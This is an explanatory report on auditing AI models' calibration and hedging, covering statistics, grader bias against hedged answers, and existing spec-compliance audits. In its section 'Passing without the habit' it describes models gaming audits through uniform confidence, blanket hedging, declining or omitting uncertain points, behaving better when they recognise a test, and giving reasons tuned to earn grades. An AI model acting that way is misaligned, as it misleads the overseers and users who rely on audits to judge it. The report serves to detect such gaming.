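A random sample may contain too few questions on a rare topic to check calibration there. If one question in 200 is about plant disease, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 of them. Spread over five confidence bands, that is ten per band, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points at 80% accuracy. An auditor who cares about plant disease therefore has to collect extra questions on it and give them less weight in the overall score. Checking many topics also produces false alarms, because at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a perfectly calibrated assistant will fail an average of one topic in 20 by chance.

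Claims made with high confidence are the hardest to check, although the bottom row of the table looks reassuring. An assistant that says "99%" but is right 97% of the time would be expected to make three errors in 100 answers instead of one. An assistant that is right 99% of the time would still make three or more errors in about 8% of such samples, and the overconfident one would make none in about 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* answers without an error rule out only error rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. To confirm that an assistant's "99.9%" on drug doses is justified, an auditor needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

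Comparing two versions of a model is harder than measuring one, because both results vary. With 400 separate answers for each version, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points, so a 5-point change after an update is suggestive but could be due to chance. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces this error, because some questions are hard for both.

### Passing without the habit

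The simplest way for an assistant to do well in a weak audit without being useful is to state the same confidence every time. Scale AI tested several OpenAI models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Two of them, o1 and o3-mini, tended to state 100% confidence in every answer. They got about 96% right, so their calibration error was only 4 points. A third model, o3, was just as accurate but stated 84% on average, and its error was 24 points. Its confidence varied, but Scale AI saw no obvious pattern in when it was low. An auditor can catch uninformative confidence statements by measuring discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on questions hard enough to produce a fair number of wrong answers.

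An assistant that hedges every answer will do well on any test that penalises only confident errors. If it gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges all 100, it has warned about all 20 errors. The auditor should therefore also report how many right answers it hedged. A more useful assistant with the same score might hedge 15 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. Its unhedged answers would then be right 93% of the time and its hedged ones 44%, which would help a user decide which answers to check.

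An assistant can also look well calibrated by answering only easy questions. Suppose it declines 40 questions out of 100, states 95% confidence in the other 60, and gets 57 of them right. Its calibration on those 60 is perfect. The auditor can check whether it was right to decline the other 40 by asking for a best guess and a probability on each, again in a copy of the conversation. If it gets 30 right, it was withholding answers it mostly knew, but if it gets only four right and says "about 10%" for each, it was right to decline. In a long answer, an assistant can do this less visibly by leaving out every point it is unsure of. To check for this, the auditor can list the important points in advance and count how many the answer covers.

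A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Multiple-choice questions are easy to recognise as tests. The auditor can ask the same question in an ordinary, slightly untidy message and compare the answers, although the change of wording could itself explain a small difference. Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which runs models through long invented conversations, has the same problem, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Conversations with real users avoid the problem, but auditors rarely have correct answers to check them against.

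Training may have taught the assistant to give whatever reasons earn high grades. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews the known weaknesses of language models as graders. They can overlook a logical error if the final result is correct, and invented references and rich formatting sway them, as they do people. An auditor can test for this by putting a false step or an invented reference into a good explanation. If the grade doesn't fall, the grader is not fit to judge reasons. It is safer to change the facts given to the assistant and check how its answer changes, because persuasive writing doesn't help it pass such a test. Forethought also suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, which makes it harder to train a model for one particular test.

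### Can a model do the grading?

Marking several thousand answers by hand is expensive, so most auditors use a language model as the grader. This is risky when the answers contain hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to factual answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The facts in the answers stayed the same, as did the reference answer that each grader could consult. The table shows the results for answers that GPT-4 had written.

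| Grader | Right answers marked right, no hedge | Right answers marked right, hedged | Wrong answers marked wrong, no hedge | Wrong answers marked wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

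Four of the five model graders marked hedged answers more harshly. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, was slightly more lenient towards them, so a newer model isn't always the safer choice. Some of the added phrases were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict grader might treat that as a refusal to answer. The hedges made almost no difference to human graders, who agreed with the original marks 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them, on a sample of 100 answers. Like the model graders, they could see the reference answer, which may be why they did better than the raters in preference training, who tend to mark down doubt.

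Hedges can also reverse a grader's ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut that to 22.8%. The size of the effect depends on the grader and the task. When GPT-4o picked the right answer from a pair, without a reference, hedging the right one lowered its accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%.

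In an audit of stated confidence, this bias can make meaningless hedges look informative. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and hedges at random, a grader with GPT-4o's error rates from the table would mark about 78% of the unhedged answers right but only 61% of the hedged ones. The auditor would conclude that the assistant hedges on answers that are more likely to be wrong, even though the grader created the difference.

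If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, the true accuracy can be recovered:

true share right = (share marked right − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the grader marks right, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. For the hedged answers, the calculation is (0.612 − 0.114) ÷ (0.737 − 0.114) = 0.80, which is the correct figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers, as they must for hedged and unhedged answers.

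To measure the grader's error rates, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. A single figure for how well the grader agrees with them can hide poor agreement on hedged answers. A common figure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Some projects accept a grader at 0.60. Suppose one answer in five is hedged, and 80% of both hedged and unhedged answers are right. A grader with GPT-4o's error rates would pass with a kappa of about 0.65 overall, but its kappa on the hedged answers alone would be only 0.46. The sample also has to be fairly large, because people would have to mark 500 hedged answers to find 100 wrong ones.

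It may be simpler to remove the hedges before grading, so that the grader sees only the claim and the answer key. A person should check some of the edited claims, since removing "in most cases", unlike removing "probably", changes the claim.

These graders are old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that letting a grader reason first made it more robust to every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers and for famous names, but it did not test how graders treat hedging. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found several strong biases in capable graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that instructions rewarding appropriate hedging partly correct graders' preference for a confident tone. It also recommends using a grader from a different model family than the assistant,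 because models favour their own outputs.

Graders of reasoning are also hard to check because nobody can look up the right mark. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a grader based on a debate between models. Its marks on difficult conceptual questions had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, which is useful for comparing models in bulk but much too weak for judging one explanation. It's also unclear whether the correlation would hold if developers trained models to score well with this grader.

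### Existing audits

OpenAI has published a test of whether its models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking may have favoured its own answers, although people checked the grading instructions against sample answers they had labelled themselves.

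Guo and Wolfe report scores for the whole document and for its broad sections, but not for expressing uncertainty. The closest section is the one on seeking the truth. In a sample run included in the instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the small model GPT-4o mini scored 66.7% on that section and 62.2% overall. The section covers much besides uncertainty, so a model could score well on it and still be badly calibrated.

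The software lets an outsider score chosen clauses separately and use a different grader. But the test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average. For its published results, OpenAI drew 20 answers to each conversation, which doesn't increase the number of situations tested. The questions are also simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

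The main outside audit of this kind, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 questions for each statement. For the main measure, each developer's model judged whether its own answers followed that developer's document. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Results were similar when the team averaged the scores of three graders from different companies, so models' preference for their own answers probably explains little of the gap. The documents differed, though, and Google's was a 2022 set of rules for a research system called Sparrow, so we can learn little from its score about the rules Google uses now.

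SpecEval includes expressing uncertainty among the behaviours it tests, but it uses only 20 questions per statement, so the standard error at 80% compliance is about 9 percentage points. A low score can also result from a flaw in the document that sets out the behaviours. Most models did badly on a statement about preventing imminent harm, which asks for disclaimers and generic advice. Graders marked answers as violations because they explained how to perform CPR. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set principles in such documents against each other, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. Where a document asks for both directness and caution, two careful graders can disagree about whether the same hedge complies.

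Both audits measure how well a model follows a document. Forethought's proposed "epistemic virtue evals" come closer to measuring whether the statements are true. The proposed tests include calibration across many subjects, resistance to flattery, and clarity, and Forethought wants public rankings that journalists can use. An open project called *epistemic-bench* has seven measures that closely match these tests. Its web page ranks models from five companies, but every entry is labeled "demo", so the rankings aren't evidence about the real models.

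Its design is still informative. It withholds measures that rely on a model grader until the grader agrees well enough with people. The plan also includes a second, private set of questions, so that developers can't train on them. But the calibration test has only 30 multiple-choice questions, and one is about the date Constantinople fell, which any current model has memorised. If the 30 answers fall into three bands of ten at 80% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated assistant will by luck show an average gap of about 10 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The clarity test penalises vague words, but its sample questions concern settled matters such as evolution and astrology. A model could pass by never hedging, so the test also needs questions on which doubt is appropriate.

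None of these three projects reports a score for revision conditions or tests whether the reasons an assistant gives produced its answer. An auditor checking all three statements would have to add the experiments that researchers have so far run separately.

### Access and who could run the checks

Most of the audit needs only the assistant's answers.

| Check | Access needed | Who could run it |
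|---|---|---|
| Calibration and discrimination of stated confidence, and whether cited sources support the claims | Ordinary answers | Anyone with an account and an answer key, such as a consumer group or newspaper |
| Match between hedges and the model's own consistency, tests of reasons with hints and edited facts, and revision conditions | Many repeated answers, and control over the conversation | A university, regulator or testing company that pays for automated access |
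| Whether the model's reasoning mentions an influence that its answer leaves out | The full reasoning text | Anyone, for open models; otherwise the developer or an evaluator it admits |
| Whether the network holds a signal of error that the assistant doesn't report | Internal activations | Anyone with enough computing power, for open models; otherwise the developer or an evaluator it admits |

Repeated sampling is affordable, but measuring internal confidence with 20 extra answers per question increases a 400-question audit from 400 answers to 8,400. Grading can cost more than answering. In OpenAI's sample run, the grader processed 33 million tokens to mark 587 answers, or about 57,000 each, because its instructions include the whole Model Spec. A grader that only compares a claim with an answer key needs far fewer tokens.

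Automated access usually bypasses the app, including its hidden instructions, its memory and sometimes its search tool, so the auditor may be testing an assistant that no ordinary user uses. The auditor can check whether the two versions behave alike by collecting a few hundred answers by hand in the app.

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations, so they can't tell whether a confident error was an honest mistake or whether the network contained a sign that the answer was wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant doesn't need that information, because they can check from its ordinary answers how often it is right when it says "90%". The information matters more for judging whether the assistant is candid, and getting it depends on the developer giving an evaluator access to the network and the freedom to publish the result.
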